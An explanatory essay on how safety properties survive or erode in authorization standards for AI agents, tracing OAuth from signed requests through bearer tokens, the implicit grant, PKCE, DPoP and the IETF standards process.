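# How safety properties survive or erode in standards for authorizing AI agents

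## What a security standard decides and what it leaves open

Authorization in computer security determines what a piece of software may do and for whom, while authentication establishes who someone is. For most of the Web's history, the software was an ordinary application, such as a printing service that fetched a customer's pictures from a photo-sharing site. Now it is often an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose its own steps toward a goal and may read mail, change files or spend money. Companies and standards bodies are writing rules for how such agents get permission and when a person must approve their actions. Much of this work builds on older Internet security standards, whose successes and failures are publicly documented.

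A security standard is a written agreement about which messages programs exchange and which checks they make. It decides less than outsiders tend to assume, because a protection can appear in the standard but be missing from half the products, or ship in every product but be turned off by default.

### An errand and its parties

An AI assistant might read a user's calendar to find a free evening, book a dinner and pay the deposit. *Agentic AI communications* (2026) describes nearly the same errand, with a restaurant in Shenzhen. It is a personal opinion piece on the blog of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most Internet protocol standards, and it consists mostly of questions. These include how the assistant gets access to the user's credentials, how the user can limit what a booking company's agent learns, and who confirms the payment.

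A crude way to let an assistant act for a user is to give it the user's passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The outside program has to store the password, typically in readable form, and gets far more access than the job needs. The user can't revoke one program's access without changing the password, which cuts off every other program too. A break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects.

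OAuth, now the usual way for one program to act for a person at another company's service, separates four roles instead. The *user* owns the calendar. The *client* is the program that requests access, here the assistant. The *service* holds the calendar, takes the booking or charges the card. The *authorization server* is a sign-in and consent system that the service trusts, often run by the same company. In the usual sequence, the assistant sends the user's browser to the authorization server, where the user signs in without revealing the password to the assistant and agrees to the request. The authorization server sends back a temporary code, which the assistant exchanges for an *access token*, a string of data that it presents to the service with each request. The service checks the token and answers.

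Each token has a lifetime and a *scope*, the named set of permissions the user granted. Hardt left naming the scopes to whoever runs the authorization server, so OAuth does not determine how narrow each scope is. A calendar company may offer one scope for looking up free evenings and another for deleting appointments, or a single scope that covers both. Hardt also left the format and handling of tokens to companion documents. The most common kind became the bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, even if they stole it.

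### Six properties of a safe errand

The dinner errand would be reasonably safe if six things held.

1. **A stolen credential is useless.** Someone who copies the assistant's token out of a log file can do nothing with the copy. Engineers get this with a sender-constrained token, which works only together with proof that the sender holds a particular cryptographic key.
2. **A credential works at one service only.** The booking service cannot take the token it receives and use it to read the calendar. The name for this is audience restriction, and it depends on every service checking that a token was meant for it.
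3. **Authority is minimal and only narrows when passed on.** An assistant looking for a free evening has no power to delete meetings. If it hands the booking to a second agent, which is a case of delegation, that agent gets some of the assistant's authority and never more.
4. **A person approves the consequential action that actually takes place.** Consent to a deposit of 40 euros at one restaurant covers that payment and no other.
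5. **The user can withdraw permission with effect.** Removing the assistant stops it, and any agent it has passed authority to, within a known time and without disturbing other programs.
6. **A record shows who acted for whom.** If the restaurant charges the deposit twice, the logs name the user, the assistant and the booking agent, and not the user alone.

OAuth 2.0, as Hardt wrote it, supports some properties on this list better than others. It clearly made permission easier to withdraw, because each program has its own token. But a token may contain all the information a service needs to accept it, and a service that never checks with the authorization server again will keep accepting the token until it expires, even if the user has withdrawn permission. OAuth users also approve a class of actions once for a set period, whereas Property 4 requires consent to a single action. The IETF's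 blog post raises a problem with such frequent approval, called prompt fatigue, in which people who face too many requests stop reading them.

### What the requirement words commit anyone to

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the words IETF authors use to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that an implementer may have valid reasons to ignore the rule in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the full implications. MAY marks an optional feature. One vendor might include it because a market demands it and another might leave it out, but their products still have to work together.

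SHOULD, the middle word, matters a great deal in security because nobody checks the weighing it requires. A company that leaves out a protection after careful thought ships the same product as one that never considered it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, January 2025), the IETF's current advice on OAuth, puts sender-constrained access tokens, audience restriction and minimal privilege all under SHOULD. A product may therefore lack the first three properties on the list above and still claim to follow the advice, if its makers had reasons for omitting them.

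Small differences in wording also matter. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that requirement words such as "MUST" have their special meaning only in capitals. A service "MUST refuse" a request if the token was meant for a different service, but "must refuse" it, in lower case, if the token was meant for a different action. The lower case may be an editing slip, but on a strict reading only the first rule is a formal requirement.

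A protection that a standard marks as a MUST can still go unused. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) distinguishes what a product must contain from what somebody must switch on. At a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995, IETF participants agreed overwhelmingly to standardize the best security available, regardless of national policies on exporting encryption. Schiller read that decision as a duty on the people who build products. Those who deploy them may turn the protection off, for instance on a closed network where it only reduces speed. Schiller calls the deployer the "end user", but the term can include an entire enterprise. In the dinner errand, the company that runs the payment service could therefore be the one to turn the protection off, while the diner bears the loss.

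When a feature is optional, two programs need a way to agree on whether to use it. One can list the options it supports and let the other pick, or it can try an option and see whether it works. An attacker can interfere with this negotiation to cause a downgrade, in which both sides use a weak option although both support a strong one. This can happen with an OAuth add-on called Proof Key for Code Exchange. The client generates a secret for each sign-in and sends a fingerprint of it with the first request and the secret itself with the second. The authorization server then checks that they match. If an attacker strips out the fingerprint, a lax server skips the check and continues. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require the server to reject a secret that arrives without an earlier fingerprint, so that tampering stops the exchange.

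A busy developer who connects an assistant to a calendar will probably keep the software library's default settings, so defaults matter more than their place in most standards suggests.

### From draft to standard, without police

Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, the IETF's form of working document. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) describes these drafts as having no formal status, and they expire after six months without a change. (That document, a revision of the IETF's rules, is itself an Internet-Draft. In July 2026 the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page listed it as under final review in its working group.) The existence of a draft on agent authorization is therefore not evidence that anyone besides its writers agrees with it.

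Agreement on a standard usually comes from a working group, which decides by what IETF participants call rough consensus. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, stresses that this is not voting. The chair may ask people in the room to hum for or against a proposal, but a hum only starts the discussion. Consensus depends on whether the group has answered each technical objection, so a hundred people in favour may fail to make a consensus if five opponents have a point that nobody has dealt with. Resnick's strongest criticism is of horse-trading, where two camps drop their objections to each other's designs and the group includes both. Both objections then remain unanswered, and the standard contains two options that someone will later have to negotiate between.

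Once the working group has finished with a document, the Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of senior participants, invites public comment for at least two weeks and then decides whether to approve it. An approved document joins the RFC series and normally doesn't change after that, so corrections require a new RFC. A document can usually become a Proposed Standard, the entry level, before anyone has implemented it. The higher level, Internet Standard, requires at least two independent implementations that work together and are widely used. Many RFCs are not standards, and some are only informational.

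An IETF standard doesn't compel a company to do anything. In *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, Alvestrand (2004) defined a standard as a description of how to do something for those who wish to do it, with no attempt to mandate or police its use. Nottingham (2024), in *There Are No Standards Police*, argues that this is a strength. Voluntary adoption tests a standard after the committee has finished, so the committee doesn't have to get everything right, and hundreds of published standards have failed that test without much harm. When companies do have to conform, it is mainly because they need to work with everybody else. A website, for example, has to conform to what browsers do. Companies also don't have to bring their protocols to the IETF. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, was developed outside it.

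### Company interests, options and haste

If adoption is the real test of a standard, it matters what drives adoption. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) compared some protocols that spread with some that did not. The most important factors were filling a real need and being useful to early adopters before the rest of the Internet joined in. Good design and security did not seem to matter much for early success. Thaler and Aboba picked these case studies to illustrate their point, so the cases support hypotheses better than general laws. Several hypotheses about safety follow from them.

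Company interests might weaken a standard where one party pays for a protection and another benefits. Thaler and Aboba found that protocols spread most easily when the same party does both. They give the example of multicast, which sends one stream to many receivers and so cut into the income of network providers that charged by the amount of data. By the same logic, a protection that costs the assistant's maker and benefits only the diner would tend to end up as a SHOULD, or off by default. Users are poorly placed to object. Nottingham's *The Internet is for End Users*, a 2020 statement for the Internet Architecture Board, holds that the IETF should favour end users when interests conflict, but concedes that outsiders rarely take part until a change hurts them. Company interest can also do a lot to strengthen security. SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, beat its rivals because it protected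 the people who installed it. A payment company that has to refund fraud should likewise want strong tokens. Blaming company interest for a weak standard would require evidence that a company argued against a protection it would have had to pay for, since a protection can also be missing because nobody thought of it.

Optional features may weaken a standard, but they are also how new protections get added to it. Hardt warned in 2012 that OAuth's "many optional components" would probably produce products that could not work together, and every weak option that survives is also a target for downgrade attacks. However, an update that still works with older software has a better chance of spreading, and Thaler and Aboba observe that protocols with security flaws can survive if they are extensible enough to be fixed later. The damaging kind of option would be a weak mode that stays in use between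 products that both support the strong one.

Haste is harder to judge, because the harm it does appears late. Attackers take little interest in a protocol until many people use it, so the flaws in a hurried design rarely cause trouble while it is being written. WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, misused its cipher but spread widely because there was no alternative. According to Schiller, protocols designed only for protected networks tend to end up on the open Internet, and by the time anyone notices, it is too late to add security. Moving slowly also does harm. Alvestrand wrote that documents which arrive a year after the core decisions are far less useful, and a careful standard for agents would protect few people if every company had already shipped its own. The evidence of haste to look for is an objection that the designers knew about and put off.

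### Why nobody moves first

Suppose a standard still allows a weak option that everyone now regrets. In this invented example, ten calendar services compete, and a hundred client programs connect to all of them. Ninety of the clients can use sender-constrained tokens. The other ten can only send bearer tokens, and every service accepts both kinds.

A service that starts to refuse bearer tokens immediately loses 10% of its clients, and their users can go to any of nine competitors where those clients still work. Suppose token theft loses each service only 1% of its business, because most of the harm falls on users. The service would lose ten points to gain one, so it waits. The makers of the ten old clients wait too, because their programs work everywhere. If all ten services refused bearer tokens on the same day, the old clients would have to upgrade or lose the whole market, and after some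 weeks of complaints each service would be about a point better off. But even if everyone knows this, a service that goes first still loses. Meanwhile, the ninety modern clients may not be safe either, because attackers can try to steer them to the weak mode at any service that still accepts it.

This is lock-in: a design persists because abandoning it would break too much that depends on it. The same arithmetic suggests that lock-in could end if the share of old clients fell below 1%, if a serious theft made waiting more harmful, if a regulator or industry group set a common date, or if one service were so large that clients would upgrade rather than leave. Standards bodies face the same pressure as companies. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that following their advice may break connections with existing systems, and ask for upgrades "as soon as feasible". Under the rules that Salz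 and Bradner describe, an old standard may keep its status alongside its replacement because people still use it.

### Measuring repair time

To compare how long such situations last, one can record when a weakness became public, when the standard changed to forbid or replace the weak option, and when major products began to refuse it. Repair time consists of the two intervals between these dates. The first mostly reflects how standards bodies work, and the second mostly reflects how strong the lock-in is, though products sometimes refuse a weak option before the standard changes.

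In the October 2012 OAuth standard, Hardt recommended encryption for the step that returns the user's browser to the client, but did not require it, because encryption was then "a significant hurdle for many client developers". Hardt warned in the same passage that going without it could have a severe impact. In January 2025, Lodderstedt and colleagues prohibited sending those responses over unencrypted network connections. The rule changed twelve years and three months after the warning was published, not counting any time that products took to enforce it.

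## OAuth 2.0 and the move from signed requests to bearer tokens

A small group of web developers finalized OAuth 1.0 in October 2007 and revised it in June 2009. *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010) documented it as an informational text for the IETF, where a working group was already preparing a successor for the standards track. A program using OAuth 1.0 normally signed each request with secret keys. With OAuth 2.0, released in October 2012, it normally just sends a bearer token. The change gave up the first property of a safe errand, that a stolen credential is useless. Drafts and public arguments from the time show fairly well who wanted the change and why.

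### One request in each version

In Hammer-Lahav's example, a user, Jane, wants a printing site to print a holiday picture that she keeps at a photo-sharing site. By the time the printing site asks for the picture, it has two pairs of credentials, one that identifies the printing site and one that represents Jane's permission. Each pair consists of an identifier, which the printing site sends with the request, and a secret, which it does not send. The printing site then takes four steps.

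1. It writes out the request in a fixed form, including the service's address, the name of the picture, Jane's token, the time and a nonce, which is a random string that it will use only once.
2. It joins its two secrets to make a key.
3. It runs the text and the key through HMAC-SHA1, a function whose short result nobody can feasibly compute without the key.
4. It sends the request with this result attached as a signature.

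The signature is HMAC-SHA1(client secret & token secret, request text), where "&" is a literal character between the two secrets. The photo site has the same secrets and repeats the calculation. If the signatures match and the nonce is new, it sends the picture.

A thief who finds a copy of this request in a log gains almost nothing. The photo site will refuse a second request with the same nonce, and asking for a different picture would require a new signature. A dishonest service that receives a signed request can't reuse it at another service, because the address is part of the signed text. The signature therefore also provided the second property, that a credential works at only one service.

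The signature did not cover most of what a client might upload, so an attacker on an unencrypted connection could alter that content. The attacker could also read everything sent. The photo site had to keep the secrets in readable form to check signatures, so a thief who stole its database could act for any user. Signing was also optional, because OAuth 1.0 included a method called PLAINTEXT, in which the client sends the two secrets themselves and relies on TLS, the protocol that encrypts secure web connections, to protect them.

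The OAuth 2.0 request is much shorter. In a companion document on bearer tokens, Michael Jones and Hardt gave a three-line example: the item the client wants, the name of the service, and the word "Bearer" followed by the token. The service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request. This check does not show whether the sender is the program that originally received the token, and Hardt acknowledged that the main OAuth 2.0 document offers no method for finding out. Anyone who steals a copy of the token can therefore request every picture it covers until it expires.

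Jones and Hardt also required other protections for the token. Clients must always use TLS and check the service's certificate, so that they don't send the token to an impostor. The token's lifetime must be limited, but the suggested one-hour limit is only a SHOULD, as is audience restriction. TLS protects the token only in transit, and Jones and Hardt warned that the encryption may end at a front-end machine, leaving the token exposed on its way to the server behind it. They also let services accept tokens inside web addresses, even though the addresses were highly likely to be logged, and said they included this method "to document current use".

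| | OAuth 1.0 with signatures | OAuth 2.0 with bearer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies one request | Cannot repeat it or change the signed parts | Can make any request in scope until the token expires |
| A dishonest service receives the request | Cannot use it elsewhere | Can use the token at any other service that accepts it |
| Someone listens on the connection | Can read the request and the answer unless the service adds TLS | Sees encrypted traffic |
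| Duration of the credential | Until Jane's permission ends | Ideally an hour or less, after which the client needs a new token |
| Limits on what the client may do | Each service invents its own method | A common scope field, with names that each authorization server chooses |
| What a service needs to check requests | Readable secrets for every client and user | A key for checking tokens, or a link to the authorization server |

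OAuth 2.0 improved on OAuth 1.0 in some ways. It required encryption, whereas OAuth 1.0 allowed signed requests to be sent unencrypted, and it gave clients a standard way to ask for limited permissions. It also introduced refresh tokens, which a client sends only to the authorization server to get new access tokens. This lets access tokens be short-lived without making the user approve the client again each time one expires.

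### Who wanted signatures gone

Developers found signatures hard to produce. Before signing, a client had to decode the request's parameters, encode them again under special rules, sort them by name and join them. A space, for example, had to become "%20", although web forms usually turn it into "+". Hammer-Lahav warned that web programming tools might encode characters differently, and one different character would make the signature fail.

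Developers were still complaining about OAuth 1.0's signatures in 2012. In *oAuth 2.0 / Eran Hammer's Resignation* (Willmott, 2012), a discussion thread among API developers, Jesse Emery said that even people who had figured out signing hated it, because they could no longer view a service's response in a browser. Ed Anuff thought OAuth 1.0 had never appealed much to anyone except its drafters, largely because of signatures. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *OAuth 2.0 Standard Editor Quits, Takes Name Off Spec* (2012) had tried OAuth 1.0 on a mobile device and saw no security benefit in sorting the parameters. Sorting helps indirectly, because the client and server have to arrange the text identically for their signatures to match.

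OAuth 1.0 posed a different problem for large companies, because any system that checks a request needs the secrets used to sign it. This is manageable for one website, but a company with hundreds of services has to give all of them access to the secrets or have a central system check every request. Employees of Microsoft, Yahoo! and Google proposed an alternative in *OAuth Web Resource Authorization Profiles (OAuth WRAP)* (Tom, Eaton and colleagues, 2009), dated 5 November 2009. In the version they submitted to the IETF in January 2010, Hardt, Tom and colleagues (2010) explained that the systems that authorize requests may be separate from the services "for scale and security reasons".

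In one of their examples, Jane wants a music site to post the song she is playing to her page at a status site. An authorization server writes a token that lists Jane, the music site, the permission, the status site as the intended audience and an expiry time one hour away. It signs the token and gives it to the music site. The status site can check the signature with a single key that it shares with the authorization server, and doesn't need Jane's secrets or the music site's. Because the signature is now on the token instead of the request, it proves that the authorization server wrote the token, but not that the program presenting it is the music site.

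WRAP relied on TLS to protect requests. Its authors' employers could easily afford this, but getting a TLS certificate was a new burden for a hobbyist on a shared web server. This helps explain why Hardt recommended but did not require encryption for the browser's return to the client, a concession that mainly helped small developers.

OAuth Wiki's *OAuth WRAP* calls WRAP the basis for OAuth 2.0, and Hardt named both WRAP and OAuth 1.0 as sources for the standard. The working group's first draft, Hammer-Lahav's *OAuth 2.0* (2010), credited three of WRAP's four authors, along with two people from Facebook and one from Twitter.

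OAuth 2.0 still left room for signed requests. Hardt gave examples of both a bearer request and a "MAC" request, in which the client signs parts of the request with a key it receives along with the token. But the details of MAC were in a separate draft, edited by Hammer-Lahav, that was still unfinished in October 2012. Developers using OAuth 2.0 therefore had a published standard for bearer tokens but not for signed requests.

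### Hammer's resignation

Hammer-Lahav, by then writing as Eran Hammer, resigned as lead author and editor in June 2012, after three years and more than two dozen drafts. Hammer (2012) gave the reasons in a blog post on 26 July and blamed "death by a thousand cuts", not any single incident. Passages quoted on Slashdot and in Willmott's thread contain three main charges:

- Companies selling to or representing large enterprises had dominated the work, and independent web developers could not compete with them.
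- The group had settled its disputes by adding options, and the protocol had become a framework under which nearly anything could count as OAuth 2.0.
- Without signatures, the tokens were less secure.

Hammer expected OAuth 2.0 to spread anyway, for lack of alternatives, and predicted major security failures within a couple of years.

The first charge fits some parts of the text better than others. Jordan Reed, a participant in Willmott's thread who worked mostly on enterprise software, had watched the drafts change from early versions that described concrete steps for combining OAuth with SAML, an older standard that organizations use to pass sign-in information to each other. After other enterprises asked about the different systems they used, a general description of how someone might write an extension replaced those steps. That change supports Hammer, but the loss of signatures does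 not, because WRAP came from companies that ran some of the largest services on the Web, and independent web developers in the thread also disliked signing. The drafts listed Yahoo! as Hammer's own affiliation. Another participant, Jon Moore, rejected the division between web and enterprise, since enterprises also want interfaces that are easy to use and web developers also want security. Moore attributed the failure to a community that could not reach rough consensus.

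Hardt largely concedes the second charge by warning about incompatible products. The changes in title may also support it. The title was *The OAuth 2.0 Protocol Framework* in December 2010 (Hammer-Lahav, Recordon and Hardt, 2010) and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Protocol* by July 2011 (Hammer-Lahav, Recordon and Hardt, 2011), and "Framework" returned in the final version. Hammer described the renaming as a compromise, but the word had first appeared in the title while he was still an editor.

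Other implementers had noticed the same problem. *OAuth is not a protocol* (2012), by a project manager who had worked on the OAuth server at Yandex, a Russian Internet company, criticizes the standard for leaving so many details to each implementer. Still, Hammer exaggerated when he wrote that "pretty much anything" could comply. Hardt required authorization codes to be single-use and clients to use TLS whenever they send an access token, so a product that ignores either rule does not comply.

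Rob Richards, one of the contributors whom Jones and Hardt thanked, defended the result in Willmott's thread. He called true interoperability in a simple protocol "a pipe dream" because everybody has different requirements, and pointed to work on a format that would let clients discover what a server supports. Francois Lascelles, who built access control for enterprises, argued that OAuth 2.0 only needed to standardize how a client gets a token, and that leaving the rest open made it more useful to companies with existing security systems. Supporters could also point out that OAuth 2.0 already worked. Google required it for a large and growing share of its programming interfaces, and developers could use ready-made libraries. But developers would have supported nearly any method that Google chose, so OAuth 2.0's success there is little evidence that a small company could publish an interface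 and expect existing clients to connect.

Hammer was right about the security risk of a token that escapes from the encrypted connection. *OAuth 2.0 and the road to Hell*, a reply that reused Hammer's title, came from a developer who was writing an OAuth 2.0 library at the time. The developer agreed that signatures should come back but praised the new version for needing fewer steps. A Slashdot commenter disagreed, arguing that a delegation system needs exactly the kind of token that anyone can pass on, and that building cryptography into the authorization protocol as well as the connection is redundant. The argument has some force, since a dinner assistant could hand a bearer token to a booking agent without extra machinery, but a thief could use a stolen token just as easily. Richards suggested that anyone who wanted signatures could use OAuth 2.0 with the signing extension, which was still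 a draft.

Hammer's prediction is harder to assess. According to Dark Reading's *The Road To Hell Is Authenticated By Facebook*, a security researcher named Homakov later found a way to obtain credentials for applications that a Facebook user had already authorized, and alluded to Hammer's warning when describing it. The attack also relied on a bug in Chrome. The fix Homakov was discussing with Facebook concerned the step that returns a code to the client, which happens before the client has a token to present. So this case supports Hammer's general worry about OAuth 2.0 more than the specific argument for signing requests.

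### What the standard left open

Hardt expected later documents to fill many of the gaps. In October 2012, the following matters were optional or undefined:

- how a client registers with an authorization server, and how to deal with unregistered clients
- how a client finds the server's addresses and learns which features it supports
- what a token contains, how long it lasts and how a service checks it
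- which scopes exist and what they mean
- whether the authorization server issues refresh tokens, and whether it replaces them after each use
- which method a client uses to prove its identity
- whether a client that can keep a secret has to register the address to which users return
- which of four methods, or any later extension, a client uses to obtain a token

Some of these gaps mostly cause inconvenience. A client that doesn't know a server's address fails immediately, and its developer looks the address up. But a service that never checks whether a token was meant for it works as expected until someone exploits the omission, so normal testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

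Two of the four methods for obtaining a token were risky in themselves. The implicit method sends the token to the user's browser as part of a web address. This makes some applications faster, but it can expose the token to other software, and the authorization server doesn't authenticate the client. In the password method, the user types a password into the client, which exchanges it for a token. Hardt acknowledged that this "maintains the password anti-pattern" that OAuth was supposed to eliminate, and said people often used it to migrate older systems. The IETF later spent years narrowing these choices and bringing back proof that a client holds a key.

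### Vendor interest, options and speed

The case for blaming vendor interest is moderately strong. Large companies would have had to pay for checking signatures across all their services, and their employees wrote the proposal that removed this cost. But they also had a security reason, because fewer machines would hold users' secrets, and many small developers wanted to drop signatures too. Vendor interest probably explains the separate authorization server and the self-contained token better than it explains the loss of signatures, which might well have happened without WRAP.

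Signing did not survive as an alternative because it was optional. Hardt told clients not to use a type of token they don't support, and no rule required them to support both types. A service that issued only MAC tokens would therefore have lost every client that supported only bearer tokens. The calendar services in the earlier example faced the same problem, but in OAuth 2.0 it was present when the standard came out. If the working group had made signed requests mandatory to implement, services could have switched them on later without losing clients, although developers might have resisted the standard.

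Speed influenced the early work on OAuth 2.0 more than the later work. In the January 2010 version of WRAP, the security considerations section contained only a note that it still had to be written. The working group had its first draft three months later, but then took two and a half years to finish the standard. *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, 2013), the detailed security analysis, came out three months after the standard, but a draft already existed by then, and Hardt referred readers to it. The designers knew the main risks of bearer tokens and described them at length.

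Companies began using OAuth 2.0 before its text was final. Developers could try it by copying a token into a request, and this simplicity helped it spread. Emery expected most developers to imitate Facebook's or Foursquare's version instead of working from the specification. In July 2012, Anuff noted that most public web services seemed to follow drafts from around the tenth, which dates from 2010. Any protection the working group added after those drafts had to be adopted by products that already worked without it.

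## OAuth after 2012 and its repair by later documents

OAuth 2.0 left many choices open, and two of them, the *implicit grant* and the bearer token, have needed long repairs. The implicit grant delivers an access token through the user's browser. The IETF now advises against using the implicit grant and recommends an alternative to bearer tokens, but it has forbidden neither.

### How the implicit grant worked

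In 2012 a script running in a web page usually couldn't send a request to another company's server and read the answer, because browsers kept sites apart. It therefore had no good way to exchange a temporary code for a token. It couldn't keep a secret either, since anyone can read the code of a web page. The implicit grant avoided both problems by skipping the exchange:

1. The application sends the browser to the authorization server and asks for a token directly.
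2. The user signs in and agrees.
3. The server sends the browser back to the application's address, with the token attached after a "#" sign.
4. The browser keeps the part after the "#", called the fragment, to itself, and a script in the page reads the token from it.

The main security argument for the design rested on the fourth step, because the token would not reach the web server or its logs. Browsers later began attaching the old fragment when a site forwards a visitor to a new address that has no fragment of its own. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain how this can expose the token. Many sites contain a page that forwards visitors to whatever address a link specifies. If an authorization server accepts that page as a return address, the browser can carry the token on to an attacker's site. Servers made this easier when they matched return addresses against loose patterns instead of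 comparing them exactly. Tokens could also remain in the browser's history.

Changes in browsers also removed the original reason for the implicit grant. Cross-Origin Resource Sharing lets a server allow calls from scripts on other sites, so a page can now exchange a code for a token like any other client.

### Errors in deployed products

Researchers found serious faults in OAuth products almost immediately. *The Devil is in the (Implementation) Details* (Sun and Beznosov, 2012) examined the sign-in systems of Facebook, Microsoft and Google, along with 96 popular websites that accepted Facebook accounts. It found several ways for an attacker to read a victim's profile or sign in as the victim. Earlier mathematical analyses had found the protocol secure, but Sun and Beznosov traced the faults to design decisions that gave up security for simplicity. This finding supports Hammer's general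 complaint better than the Facebook case did.

Mobile apps made the problem worse. Chen, Pei and colleagues (2014), in *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers*, studied more than 600 popular apps. Of the 149 that used OAuth, 89 (59.7%) had implemented it incorrectly and were vulnerable. The researchers attributed the errors to parts of the OAuth documents that were confusing or did not cover mobile apps. The figure includes more than authorization failures, because many of the apps used OAuth to establish who the user was, which OAuth 2.0 was not designed to do.

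In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) built a detailed mathematical model of browsers, servers and scripts and tried to prove that the protocol itself was secure within it. They found four attacks in the process. They completed the proof after adding fixes, so it covers only products that include those fixes.

One of the four, the mix-up attack, affects clients that use several authorization servers. A dishonest server can confuse the client about which server issued a code, so the client sends an honest server's code to the dishonest one. The fix is for each server to identify itself in its response. The IETF published a standard field for this in March 2022, six years after the researchers first described the attack. Lodderstedt and colleagues now require some defence from every client that uses more than one authorization server, such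 as an assistant that connects to many companies.

### PKCE and the advice of 2025

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) was first designed to protect phone apps. A phone may let two apps claim the same return address, so a hostile app can receive a code meant for a legitimate one. The authorization server could not tell which app was presenting the code, because a secret built into an app that thousands of people have installed doesn't stay secret. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal published PKCE in September 2015 as RFC 7636. In its first request, the client sends a fingerprint of a new secret, computed with the hash function SHA-256, and it sends the secret itself when it presents the code. A thief who copies the code doesn't have the secret and can't feasibly work it out from the fingerprint. RFC 7636 also allows a "plain" method, in which the client sends the secret in place of the fingerprint.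 This fails if the attacker can read the first request, and Lodderstedt and colleagues now say that clients SHOULD avoid it.

PKCE and the change in browsers together gave web-page applications a good alternative to the implicit grant. Torsten Lodderstedt publicly urged developers to abandon the implicit grant in November 2018, but the formal advice took much longer. *OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2024) had reached the IETF's steering group as a nearly final draft by February 2024. Lodderstedt and colleagues published it as RFC 9700 in January 2025, more than nine years after PKCE.

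The new rules differ in strength. Clients that can't keep a secret MUST use PKCE, and authorization servers MUST support it, but for other clients it is only recommended. RFC 9700 says the password method MUST NOT be used, while clients SHOULD NOT use the implicit grant unless they have dealt with the ways a token can leak or an attacker can insert a different one. A company can therefore keep its old implicit clients if it believes it has done so. Even the implicit grant's replacement doesn't protect a token from a hostile script running inside the application's own page. Detailed guidance on browser applications was still a draft in December 2025. A month earlier, the minutes of the IETF working group described it as "waiting for cookies", presumably meaning the revision of the cookie standard.

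*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gives some idea of current practice. Programmers in the study wrote code with and without an AI assistant, and none of their Google OAuth programs used PKCE. The unassisted group's programs contained six kinds of critical OAuth misuse, and the assisted group's contained five. These programs were written for the study and were not products in use, but they illustrate why programmers leave out optional protection. A server that doesn't require PKCE gives them no sign that it is missing.

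*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 2,428 live Model Context Protocol servers that offered OAuth, of which 1,118 advertised automatic client registration. The researchers narrowed these by hand to 119 that they could test validly and safely from end to end. All 119 ran in open client environments, where security depends heavily on PKCE and on binding each client to its redirect URI. The sample is too small and selective to represent OAuth in general.

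### OAuth 2.1

The working group has been preparing a consolidated standard, OAuth 2.1, since 2020. It would replace the 2012 standard and the companion document on bearer tokens. It would also drop the implicit and password methods and build PKCE into the usual sequence, but would still allow bearer tokens.

According to the IETF's mid-2026 listing, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt posted draft 15 of OAuth 2.1 on 2 March 2026, and the working group planned to send the document to the steering group in December. The listing also includes a separate draft that updates the 2025 security advice to cover threats researchers have discovered since, so OAuth 2.1 will probably need companion documents almost as soon as it appears. Its main benefit may be that a buyer or regulator can ask for "OAuth 2.1" without listing a dozen corrections.

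### Tying a token to a key

Replacing bearer tokens is harder than retiring the implicit grant, because both the client and the service have to change. The first serious attempt, Token Binding, also required changes to the browser. Engineers at Microsoft and Google led the design, and the IETF published it in October 2018. The browser would create a separate key for each site and prove that it held the key while setting up an encrypted connection. The site would put a fingerprint of the key into its cookie or token. A thief who copied the token could not open a connection with the right key.

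Google decided in the same year to remove Token Binding support from Chrome. Services then had little reason to adopt it, and the OAuth version never got past a draft. *Beyond Bearer Tokens*, a set of notes from the Internet Identity Workshop, lists the mechanism as "TLS Token Binding (RIP)". Stolen tokens harm users and the services that hold their data, but the decision belonged to a browser maker, which also had to maintain the code. That fits the idea that protections erode when one party does the work and another benefits. Google had helped to design Token Binding, so its decision isn't evidence of hostility to the protection.

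RFC 8705, which the IETF published in February 2020, uses mutual TLS to tie OAuth tokens to a client's certificate, and doesn't depend on browsers adding a feature. In an ordinary encrypted connection only the server presents a certificate, but with mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server writes a fingerprint of the client's certificate into the token or stores it alongside. When the client calls the service, it has to connect with the same certificate, and the service compares the fingerprints. This works well between company servers. It is awkward for browser applications, because browsers tend to show users a confusing prompt to choose a certificate, and for services whose encryption ends at a separate front-end machine.

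Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF published as RFC 9449 in September 2023, moves the proof from the connection to the request.

1. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it asks for a token, it attaches a short signed statement, called a proof, containing its public key.
3. The authorization server ties the token to that key.
4. For every request to the service, the client signs a new proof with the method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
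5. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key is the one tied to the token.

A DPoP token copied from a log is useless without the client's private key. A copied proof might still work for a short time at the same address, so a service can record each proof's identifier and reject repeats, or supply a random value for the client to sign. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request or the part of the address after a question mark, which often contains the details of what the client is requesting.

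Lodderstedt and colleagues say that servers SHOULD use mutual TLS, DPoP or something similar. Products can lose this protection without anyone deciding to remove it. InfoQ's *Server-Side DPoP and Token Exchange in Spring Security 7* reports that Spring Security, a popular Java security library, requires developers to switch DPoP on explicitly from version 7.1. An application that upgrades can therefore silently stop enforcing it.

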